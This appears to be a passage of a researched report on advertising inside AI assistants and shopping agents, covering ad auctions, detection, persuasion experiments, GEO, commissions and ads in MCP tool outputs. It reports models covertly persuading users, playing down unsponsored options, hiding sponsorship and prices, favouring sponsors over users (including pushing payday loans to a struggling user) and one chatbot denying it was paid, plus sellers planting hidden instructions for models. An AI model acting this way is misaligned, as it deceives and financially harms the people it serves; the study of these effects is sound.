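For example, an answer about a trip to New York might have one gap after the paragraph on transport, which matches airlines 80% and hotels 20%, and another after the paragraph on accommodation, which matches airlines 10% and hotels 90%. An airline bids $2 and a hotel bids $3, each for its own genre. The airline's best gap is worth $1.60 to it (80% of $2), and the hotel's is worth $2.70 (90% of $3). If the platform allows one advertisement, the hotel wins the gap after accommodation. Under VCG it pays $1.60, the value the airline loses by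 being left out.

Broad genres weaken the guarantee of honest bidding. A budget airline would pay more to reach a family on a tight budget than to reach a business traveller, but it can make only one bid for "airlines". The researchers prove that an advertiser can gain at most 2 × ε × the highest possible value by bidding dishonestly, where ε (epsilon) combines the errors from broad genres and from poor matching. If the highest value is $5 and ε is 0.1, the limit is $1, which is a lot compared with these bids. Narrower genres and better matching would lower the limit.

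With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 gaps, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. That doesn't include the time to estimate the matches, for which the team tried using language models as judges. Thirty-six people in China rated how well ten genres suited 31 places in seven answers. The best AI judges' scores correlated with the average human rating at about 0.66, compared with 0.31 for the best embedding-based method.

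Better placement may not make people welcome advertisements in an assistant's responses. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people, 31 called them unacceptable and only two called them acceptable.

### Where readers want the advertisement

LLMAdBench measures how people react to an advertisement's position. The researchers took 258 conversations, each with a fixed answer and a matching advertisement, and placed the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time and answered six questions about each pair, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall. Each comparison came with and without a "Sponsored" label, for 18,576 judgments.

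The table shows overall preference. Each column adds up to 1, so a position that people liked no more or less than the others would score 0.25.

| Position | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Readers liked an unlabelled advertisement best when it blended into the later part of the answer. Once they knew it was an advertisement, they preferred it at the end, which is roughly where OpenAI puts its own. Labelled advertisements at the end also scored highest when readers chose which one they would be more likely to click. If real clicks follow the same pattern, a platform that labels its advertisements has little to gain from putting them inside the answer.

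Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading AI models to predict the human choices. The best were right about half the time, choosing among three options (either version or a tie). Even the most consistent model contradicted itself in 24% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. The AI judges in the genre study did better, but it is easier to see that a hotel advertisement doesn't belong in an answer about coding than to decide which of two paragraphs it should follow.

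### Can training remove the trade-off?

NaiAD is a collection of 58,999 responses that contain advertisements. AI models wrote 58,376 of them, and the other 623 come from sponsored segments of YouTube videos. Each response has scores for relevance, coherence, the advertisement's effectiveness and the reader's likely interest in clicking. People rated 684 responses, and the researchers used those ratings to correct an AI judge's scores for the rest. The collection also includes deliberately uneven examples, such as a useful answer with a weak advertisement, so that a model could learn to tell the qualities apart.

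The team found that AI models connect a question to an unrelated product mainly by appealing to shared values, a shared lifestyle, an emotional need, or a similar kind of care and craftsmanship.

Training a model on about 10,000 of the better examples improved all four scores in 100 test cases. Relevance rose from 59% to 85% of the maximum, coherence from 63% to 78%, effectiveness from 67% to 81% and interest in clicking from 54% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that serving advertisers needn't make the answer worse for users. But the original model was bad at the task, and improving a clumsy advertisement can easily benefit everyone. The conflict would appear later, with a skilled model, when the best tent for the family isn't the one whose maker is paying. The scores don't measure whether the advertised product is a good choice.

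### Can software detect and block them?

An ordinary ad blocker looks for web addresses and code associated with advertising. A sponsored sentence in an assistant's answer has neither, so a blocker would have to recognise it from its words. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven programs to do this using 44,727 answers from AI search engines, including 13,996 into which language models had inserted advertisements.

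The researchers then acted like advertisers trying to avoid detection. They had both the original and newer language models write overt and covert advertisements that appealed to either reason or emotion. The table shows the share of advertisements that three of the programs caught.

| Detection program | Style used in training | Overt, emotional, newer models | Covert, rational, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
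| ModernBERT, which labels each token | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| MPNet, which judges pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, which checks which words appear | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |

Covert advertisements were harder to detect, and advertisements that gave reasons were usually harder to detect than those that appealed to emotion. The random forest detector can run on almost any phone, but it missed more than half of the covert advertisements written by newer models. ModernBERT's performance barely dropped, but it needs more computing power than some phones have.

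False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the test, where 31% of the answers contained an advertisement. ModernBERT wrongly flagged about 0.2% of answers without advertisements, and the random forest about 5%. If only 3% of answers contained an advertisement, about 7% of ModernBERT's warnings and about two thirds of the random forest's would be wrong.

Removing an advertisement is harder than noticing it because a blocker has to find exactly where the advertisement starts and stops, or it will leave some behind or delete part of the answer. ModernBERT scored 0.80 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels when marking the exact product, advertiser and sales text in familiar advertisements. It scored 0.69 on covert, rational ones from newer models.

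Heineking and colleagues tested only advertisements that a model had added to a finished answer. If an auction instead changed the probability of every word, or chose between whole replies, there might be no separate sentence for a blocker to remove. The blocker could delete the tent shop's name, but the advice around it would still favour tents over campervans. At best, the blocker could warn the user or ask another assistant the same question.

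## What happens when the assistant is told to sell

An assistant can sell very effectively when a company instructs it to. In an experiment with 2,012 readers, 61% of those who talked to an assistant that promoted sponsored books chose one, compared with 22% of those who used a search page that only listed sponsored books first. Labelling the sponsored books made little difference. Nobody has run the same kind of test on ChatGPT's current advertisements, which appear below the answer.

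### Why people might trust a sponsored recommendation

A page of search results shows advertisements next to links from rivals, so a shopper can compare them. An assistant gives advice and recommendations in the same voice. If the parent planning a camping trip has just had good advice about keeping a tent dry, they have some reason to trust the next sentence, which recommends a particular tent. They can't tell that a shop paid for the recommendation but not the advice.

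The parent also can't see which tents the assistant left out. Search engines leave products out too, but they usually list several competitors, while an assistant may name only one or two.

The parent has also told the assistant what would persuade them. They have two small children, expect rain and can spend $300, so the assistant can present the sponsored tent as meeting each of those needs. An honest adviser would use the same details, so the sales pitch is hard to recognise.

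People don't seem to check assistants' answers carefully. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they needed to open them. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources Copilot had used. The group was small and mostly young, and Copilot wasn't selling anything. But a link to a sponsor could plausibly make an answer seem more trustworthy in the same way.

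### The e-book experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that measured which books people chose as well as what they thought of the assistant. The researchers registered their predictions and methods before running the experiments in January and February 2026. Participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it afterwards.

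The software secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. Each person used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search with placement: an ordinary search page with ten results, the first two of them sponsored but not labelled.
- Chat with placement: an assistant that showed its suggestions in a row, with the sponsored book first, and described them all neutrally.
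- Chat with persuasion: the same layout, but with instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- Persuasion with a label: the same instructions, but readers got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- Concealed persuasion: instructions to persuade people subtly, so that they wouldn't notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
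|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Anyone who noticed no bias got a detection score of zero, and everyone else scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Under open persuasion, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The average score was therefore 17.9%, low mainly because most people noticed no bias.

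Switching from search to chat made no clear difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 22.4% with search and 26.8% with chat, a gap that could easily be chance. Telling the assistant to persuade, rather than only placing sponsored books first, changed the choice of at least 47% of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book (34.4 points out of 73.2). The result didn't depend on one company's model. Each chat used one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the team found no significant differences between them.

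However, the comparison with search exaggerates the advantage of conversation, because the search page had no sales text, whereas real search advertisers write their own. Some of the gap between 22% and 61% may come from having a sales pitch at all, and testing a search page with persuasive text would have shown how much.

### How the assistants persuaded people

Salvi and his co-authors drew up a list of eleven sales tactics and used three AI models to look for them in every book description from the persuasion chats. They counted a tactic only when all three models detected it.

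Under open persuasion, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language more often for sponsored books than for other books, by 96 percentage points. They also more often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points) and made impressive claims about them that nobody could check from the catalogue (by 43 points). Demonstrably false claims were rare, with a difference of only 3 points, so fact-checking the assistants would have caught very little.

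The assistants also undersold the unsponsored books. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to these books and 42 points more likely to give them flat, minimal descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

These quieter tactics were the most strongly associated with success. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had expressed doubts about the others, and next most likely when it had barely described them. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. Readers who were easier to persuade may also have said things that prompted more caveats. But if the tactics did influence the choices, a shopper checking for bias would learn more from how the assistant describes the other tents than from its praise for the sponsored one.

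When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, they used most of these tactics less. The extra length of sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29, and the difference in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8.

Salvi and colleagues consider concealed persuasion the most worrying version because it still influenced many people and few of them noticed. But while persuasion led more people to choose a sponsored book than chat with placement only, concealment cut that increase by about 60%. It cut the increase in people who noticed bias by about the same proportion, if roughly 10% of people in the placement-only chat reported bias, as the published scores imply. A company that hid its persuasion this way would get fewer complaints mainly because it persuaded fewer people.

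### What the label changed

The label and warning roughly doubled the detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant drop. The study had enough people to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Based on the published margins of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of readers choosing a sponsored book. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part two weeks apart, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people between them.

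The models sold just as hard when the sponsored books were labeled, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and his co-authors suggest that readers noticed the label but didn't connect it with what the assistant said. That seems plausible, since readers can't tell from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the assistant has played down the other four. Some readers may not have minded the label because the assistant had convinced them they would enjoy the book.

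To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. Salvi and his co-authors take this as a sign that the assistants created genuine conviction. The evidence is weak, because about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book they had just chosen.

The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, compared with 3.2 points for chat with placement and 1.2 for search. If about 35% had kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means about one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout, so they apparently hadn't learned from the labels what the researchers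 later told them.

Nobody in the study was spending their own money, and choosing the wrong novel does little harm. People might resist more when taking out a mortgage or buying a car. But real sponsors would try to reach people who already wanted something similar, which should make persuasion easier than it was with randomly chosen books.

### Disclosure, trust and behavior

People often say they dislike advertising in an assistant's answers, but they may not dislike the answers that contain it. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, 179 people used a chatbot for writing and planning tasks, believing the study was about the chatbot's personality. The researchers divided them into six groups of about 30, three using GPT-3.5 and three using GPT-4o. For each model, one group saw no advertisements, one saw unlabelled advertisements,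 and one saw advertisements with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response.

The chatbot inserted product mentions into its answers about eight times per conversation. It even added one to a teacher's cover letter, saying that the teacher made classroom materials with the design program Canva.

People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it more helpful and credible than people who used it without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. People who saw labelled advertisements gave lower ratings than those who saw unlabelled ones, but still rated GPT-4o more helpful and credible than the ad-free group did. Each group had about 30 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

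Only about half of the 58 people shown labelled advertisements noticed the label, and at most four clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, and many of them told it to stop. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise and reported that the chatbot said no.

Participants became much more critical when the researchers asked them directly about advertising. Many called it manipulative or intrusive, including some who had just given the chatbot good ratings. Polls that ask about advertising in the abstract, such as the Ipsos one mentioned earlier, may therefore overstate how much people would react to advertisements they barely notice.

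Tang and colleagues found that people whose chatbot labelled its advertisements trusted it less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. This gives companies an incentive to label sponsored answers less clearly.

People who trust an assistant less aren't necessarily less influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an assistant that flattered and agreed with its users. Explicit warnings did not reduce the assistant's influence, although they slightly lowered trust in it (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again.

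The content of a warning may matter more than whether people notice it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw a label saying they were talking to an AI, and by 12.6 points among those who didn't. Nearly all of the first group (97.8%) remembered the label. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did make it less persuasive. A fairly similar warning in the e-book experiment had no clear effect, perhaps because people are more guarded about their political views than about which novel to read.

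*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes another option, an interface that points out an AI agent's manipulative tactics to the user. People who had the interface gave the agent an average score of 3.51 for having good intentions, compared with 5.02 among people who didn't. The group with the interface still rated the agent's advice lower after the researchers told both groups about its real incentive.

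Trust in AI in general fell in both groups by the end of that study. If this also happens outside the laboratory, an assistant that manipulates people could damage the reputation of assistants that don't, and its owner would bear only part of the harm.

### Will a model favour a sponsor over the user?

Salvi and his co-authors ordered their models to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler instruction. They gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant. In the system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that runs an assistant, they encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but left the decision to them.

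A user then asked for help choosing between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. Wu's team chose the sponsored airlines at random, so a preference for a well-known airline couldn't explain the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models were mostly following the booking company's suggestion, as a human travel agent might, but a customer who asks for a recommendation presumably expects one that suits them.

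The models recommended the expensive flight to users who seemed well off 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those who seemed poor. The extra $700 bought well-off users nothing in this test, though spending it would harm them less than it would poorer users. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for well-off users rose by 17.5 points, while the rate for poorer users didn't clearly change.

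Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests usually reduced the bias but often didn't remove it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often in over 90% of trials, even under that instruction. A company therefore can't assume that such an instruction will work and has to test it on the model it uses.

In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsored alternative in more than 90% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu's team found no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and hid the price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the expensive flight less often than most models in the first test. In this one, it never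 hid the price but almost never said that the flight was sponsored.

### The replication and the comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer users.

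The replication also tested whether a larger commission made GPT-3.5 more likely to favour the sponsor. The table shows how often it recommended the expensive flight, depending on the booking site's commission and the user's wealth.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The model's behavior depended on whether the user could afford the flight and hardly at all on the commission, so the model was probably following the suggestion wherever that seemed reasonable, rather than trying to earn the site as much money as possible.

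The exact percentages in this research are uncertain because another AI model has to classify what each reply recommended. On the same 1,000 replies, the measured rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model did the classifying. Estimates of how often the assistant hid the sponsorship varied even more, from 5% to 34%. The evidence still supports the finding that many models favour the sponsor, but small differences between models are not very reliable.

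The most alarming result is about payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. When the system prompt told the models to promote these lenders, the OpenAI models did so to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", which would include a warning against borrowing. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such mistakes inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 was a mistake, the true error rate could be about 10%, though the result would still be bad at that rate.

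Users can do a lot to protect themselves, at least when choosing a flight. The researchers added one of four short requests to the user's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the user | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
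| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table request worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open-weight models, that instruction worked nearly as well without a table, so the table may have added little. The trial didn't include a request for a table alone.

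A rule about price is also easier to write for flights than for most purchases. The camping parent may not want the cheapest tent, because they care about weight, waterproofing and how long it takes to put up in the rain. An assistant that favours a sponsor could choose columns that make the sponsor's tent look good, and a table can't show a tent that the assistant has left out. Asking for a table is still a good habit, since it takes little effort and makes it harder to skip over the alternatives.

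### How close are these tests to current products?

These experiments show what models can do when a company tells them to sell, not that any major assistant has such instructions. ChatGPT's advertisements are labeled and appear below an answer written by separate software. The most similar version in the e-book experiment was chat with placement, in which the assistant described every book neutrally and sold few more sponsored books than expected by chance. Unlike ChatGPT's advertisements, however, those books were unlabeled and appeared among the assistant's own suggestions.

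OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which chat with users on an advertiser's behalf, more closely resemble the persuasion versions. The user should know who the agent works for, but most readers in the e-book experiment chose a sponsored book even though they had been warned. The tent shop also has no reason to have its agent mention another shop's tents, so the parent would have to return to ChatGPT or use a search engine to compare them.

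Booking sites and online shops already run assistants that recommend what the company sells, and Wu's flight test resembles one of these more than it resembles ChatGPT. Researchers could test such assistants from outside by asking for the same product many times and counting how often they recommend a more expensive item when an equivalent cheaper one is in stock. Because the researchers couldn't see the commissions, frequent expensive recommendations wouldn't prove that sponsorship was the cause, but shoppers could use the results to judge how far to trust the advice.

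## How sellers reach the models and agents that choose for users

A seller can reach an assistant's users without buying an advertisement beside the answer. It can change its web pages so that the assistant is more likely to recommend them, pay a commission on sales, or try to influence a shopping agent that chooses on the user's behalf. Most page changes that consultants recommend show no clear effect in careful comparisons. But paying for a place near the top of a shop's listings can change most of what some agents buy.

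### How an assistant finds the pages it cites

When the camping parent asks ChatGPT for a good family tent, the model may answer from what it learned in training, or it may search the web first. If it searches, it rewrites the question as several queries, gets a ranked list of pages, and cites a few of them in its answer.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) observed these steps by sending 651 questions about US home internet service to one of OpenAI's small models through the company's interface for software developers (API). The model wrote about four queries per search, consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. It never cited a page that its search hadn't returned.

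A high Google ranking helps little here. Of the pages the model retrieved, 97% were not in Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there.

The model also named brands from memory. In 46% of the cases where it brought up a brand the question hadn't mentioned, none of its cited pages named that brand. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the model product descriptions and told it that the brand names had been assigned at random. The same description still reached the model's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. Advertising that makes a company famous elsewhere might therefore also make assistants more likely to recommend it, although the experiment didn't test that.

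### Does generative engine optimization work?

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means changing web pages so that assistants cite them or mention their owners more often. Consultants often suggest adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box, details about the author, or schema.org markup, code that labels a page's contents for software.

The industry's favourite statistic is that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, traces it to an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 five pages and asked it to write an answer from them. Adding quotations to one page raised its share of the answer, weighted towards text near the beginning, from 19.3% to 27.2%. That is a 41% increase, but the researchers had already given the model the page, whereas a real page first has to be retrieved.

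Chen and Koudas looked for the effect of GEO in 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Pages with the recommended features got more citations, but mainly because popular websites use these features more. Lists of frequently asked questions appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. When the researchers compared pages within the same website, the advantage disappeared.

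| Feature | Difference in citations, all websites compared | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author details | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Within a website, pages that more closely matched the questions people asked were cited more often. A match one standard deviation closer went with 14.1% more citations when measured on the title, and 15.5% more when measured on the best-matching paragraph. The tent shop would probably do better with a page called "Which tent keeps a family of four dry?" than with a summary box. However, this wasn't an experiment, and pages on the same website may differ in other ways.

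*C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested methods of rewriting pages for assistants and found most of them largely ineffective. By Martinez's count, only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement. The gains also shrank as more websites adopted the methods, since an answer has room for only a few sources. Martinez describes another experiment, which included the search step. Rewriting only the main text of pages made the system cite them about 6% less often, because its search became less likely to find them.

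There is very little evidence on whether optimizing pages for AI assistants brings shops the visitors they want. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), Martinez used one website's logs to compare optimized and unoptimized pages. Visits from ChatGPT to the whole site rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unoptimized pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. Martinez estimated that the changes brought an extra 82% in visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 154%. A more conservative check, which looked for similar jumps at times when nobody had changed the pages, gave a p-value of 0.16, so the extra visits could be due to chance.

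### Why a shop can't easily tell

For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 80 questions 20 times each and recorded the data its website sent to the browser. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages ChatGPT considered for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. Websites recurred across runs more consistently than individual pages did.

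Google Search and OpenAI's API together found only about 26% of the pages that this version of ChatGPT cited. Chen and Koudas also used the API, so their exact percentages may not match what ordinary users see.

Suppose ChatGPT cites the tent shop in 30% of its answers to a certain question. If the shop asks the question ten times, it will usually see between one and five citations, so a consultant who rewrites the page and reports a rise from two citations to four has not shown that the rewrite worked. Even a real gain may not last, because the cited pages change over time. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's citations of a website's pages in one two-week period accounted for only 14% of the variation in citations between those pages in a two-week period ten weeks later.

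Some sellers try to deceive the model, for example with invented reviews or instructions hidden from human readers. Martinez concludes that researchers have shown this can work on commercial systems, though the companies have since changed their products. Filters catch some of this deception, but a strict filter can also penalize small shops that describe their products honestly.

Money spent on GEO doesn't replace the advertising revenue that Google and publishers lose, since most of it presumably goes to consultants and staff. Publishers may still be able to sell favourable articles. In a second set of questions, about little-known business software, the odds that ChatGPT named a company were about 40 times higher when it cited another website's page about that company. This gives small companies a good reason to pay for such articles, which would bring paid content into recommendations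 that the assistant's owner regards as unpaid.

### Product feeds and checkout

A product feed is a file in which a shop lists its products, prices and stock, so that an assistant doesn't have to extract this information from web pages. Google has collected feeds for its shopping results for many years, and since 2020 it has shown many of the products without charging the shops. OpenAI accepts feeds for ChatGPT's product results.

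In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It said more than a million Shopify shops would follow. Sellers still handled orders and delivery, and they paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. In March 2026, OpenAI said the first version hadn't been flexible enough. It let shops use their own checkouts instead and shifted its focus to helping people find products.

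Google was expanding its checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app around the same time. In January 2026 it introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared set of technical rules for orders placed through AI agents. It had developed the protocol with companies including Shopify, Walmart and Target.

Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which it began testing in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app. In January 2026, some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

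### How a commission differs from a bid

Charging shops a commission looks more honest than having them bid for clicks. A shop that bids pays for each click whether or not anyone buys, and can get a better place by bidding more. Under a commission, the shop owes nothing until it makes a sale. If every shop pays the same percentage, none of them can buy a better place, and the assistant's owner has a reason to recommend products that people will want.

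But a commission also rewards the owner for recommending expensive products. For example, the assistant might choose between a $300 tent that 10% of users would buy and a $450 tent that 8% would buy. At a 4% commission, the owner earns an average of $1.20 each time the assistant recommends the cheaper tent and $1.44 each time it recommends the more expensive one. Refunding the commission on returns can reverse this incentive. If buyers return 5% of the cheaper tents and 25% of the more expensive ones, the averages become $1.14 and $1.08.

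Different commission rates bring back some of the problems of bidding, because a shop can offer a higher percentage to get recommended. Even a uniform rate favours shops that pay it over shops that don't. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that products with the feature got no preference in ChatGPT's results. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. An assistant also earns no commission for telling the parent to borrow a tent.

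Commissions may also earn an assistant's owner less than advertisements. A 4% commission on a $300 tent is $12. If advertisers pay $3 a click, four clicks earn the same amount, so the commission pays better only if more than one in four of the people who would have clicked go on to buy. Few shops sell to that large a share of their visitors. This could be one reason OpenAI put more effort into advertising while it scaled back its checkout, although it hasn't said so.

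### What is an advertisement worth when software reads it?

Much advertising works by catching people's attention or making a brand feel familiar. A shopping agent can compare every tent on a page by weight, price and waterproofing, so a paid placement should be worth very little if the agent chooses well. Experiments show that many agents do not yet choose well enough for this to be true.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI agents choose from pages of products in a mock online shop. According to Columbia Business School, every model preferred products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left, Claude Sonnet 4 the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. A "Sponsored" label made the agents less likely to choose a product, and an "Overall Pick" badge made them more likely to. A seller could therefore pay for an advertisement and lose sales because of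 its label. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

*CAVEAT* (2026) found that sponsored places helped sellers greatly. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a shopping agent at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model thinks before acting. The agent bought the best product every time when there were no sponsored places, but 63.3% of the time when there were. When the researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored place, the agent bought it in 48 of 60 trials, up from none in 60.

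The two results may both be right. *CAVEAT* put its sponsored products near the top of the results, so the benefit of the position could have outweighed any harm from the label. The low reasoning setting probably mattered too. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models did less reasoning. The agents also looked at more products than human shoppers do and penalized low-ranked products less.

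*PriceBench* (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order changed. Five of the models picked the first hotel in the list regardless of its price or what it offered.

If the tent shop makes $100 on each tent, a place on a shopping site that moves 80% of purchases, as in *CAVEAT*, would be worth up to $80 each time such an agent went shopping, many times the price of a click in ChatGPT. Shops would bid against each other for the place, so most of that money would go to the site's owner. But the place would lose this value once the agent's developer fixed the weakness or let the model reason for longer, and users who noticed that they kept getting worse tents would have good reason to demand that. Until then, the risk is greatest for small purchases, where a developer may not want to use much computing on the choice.

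### Whose agent is it?

Earlier experiments showed that models often favour a sponsor when a company tells them to. An agent's role may have a similar effect without a direct order. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied whom the agent worked for. According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), the "Sponsored" label deterred agents less when their instructions said they worked for a booking platform.

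This would matter to anyone who uses a booking site's own agent. The site could truthfully say that it had never told the agent to prefer sponsored hotels, and still sell more of them than it would through an agent working for the traveller. A mild effect could be reasonable, since marking down a good hotel because it is labelled as sponsored doesn't help the traveller. How much the effect matters depends on whether agents in this role choose worse hotels or only stop avoiding advertised ones.

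An agent can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with simulated shoppers. If a parent is shopping for a tent and the sponsor's tent is light but leaks, the agent could ask how far they will carry it and never ask about rain. It could then recommend the sponsor's tent as the best match for everything the parent said. An auditor who only compared the recommendation with the parent's answers would find nothing wrong.

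### Advertisements delivered to agents

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting them to outside software. An MCP server offers tools, such as a hotel search. The agent sends the tool a request and gets back text, which the model reads before it answers the user. The server's operator can put an item in that text that a seller has paid to include.

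Few MCP servers carry advertising so far. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 servers open to the public and found signs of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. When the team sent requests to the servers' tools, 226 servers returned advertisements. Of 122,656 MCP programs that people can download and run, 52 carried advertising.

These are minimum figures, because fewer than half of the testable tools returned a usable result, and the team couldn't examine servers that require a login. The number of servers is also a poor guide to how many advertisements agents read, since one popular shopping server could deliver more advertisements than hundreds of obscure ones.

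The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target agents or chat apps, but operators themselves had inserted at least 54% of the advertisements. Most of these were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys something. An affiliate link doesn't necessarily change which products the server returns, but like any commission, it gives the operator a reason to favour expensive ones.

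Many tools matched their advertisements to the request. In tests, repeating a request produced almost identical advertisements, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by 0.42 when the topic changed, and by 0.40 when only the user's purpose changed, for example from general interest to buying.

Disclosure was poor. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements had an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and 42.2% gave the agent no sign that they were advertising. About 65% of the links hid the website they led to. A standard ad-blocker list matched only 4.5% of the links, because most links start with the operator's own address or an ordinary shop's.

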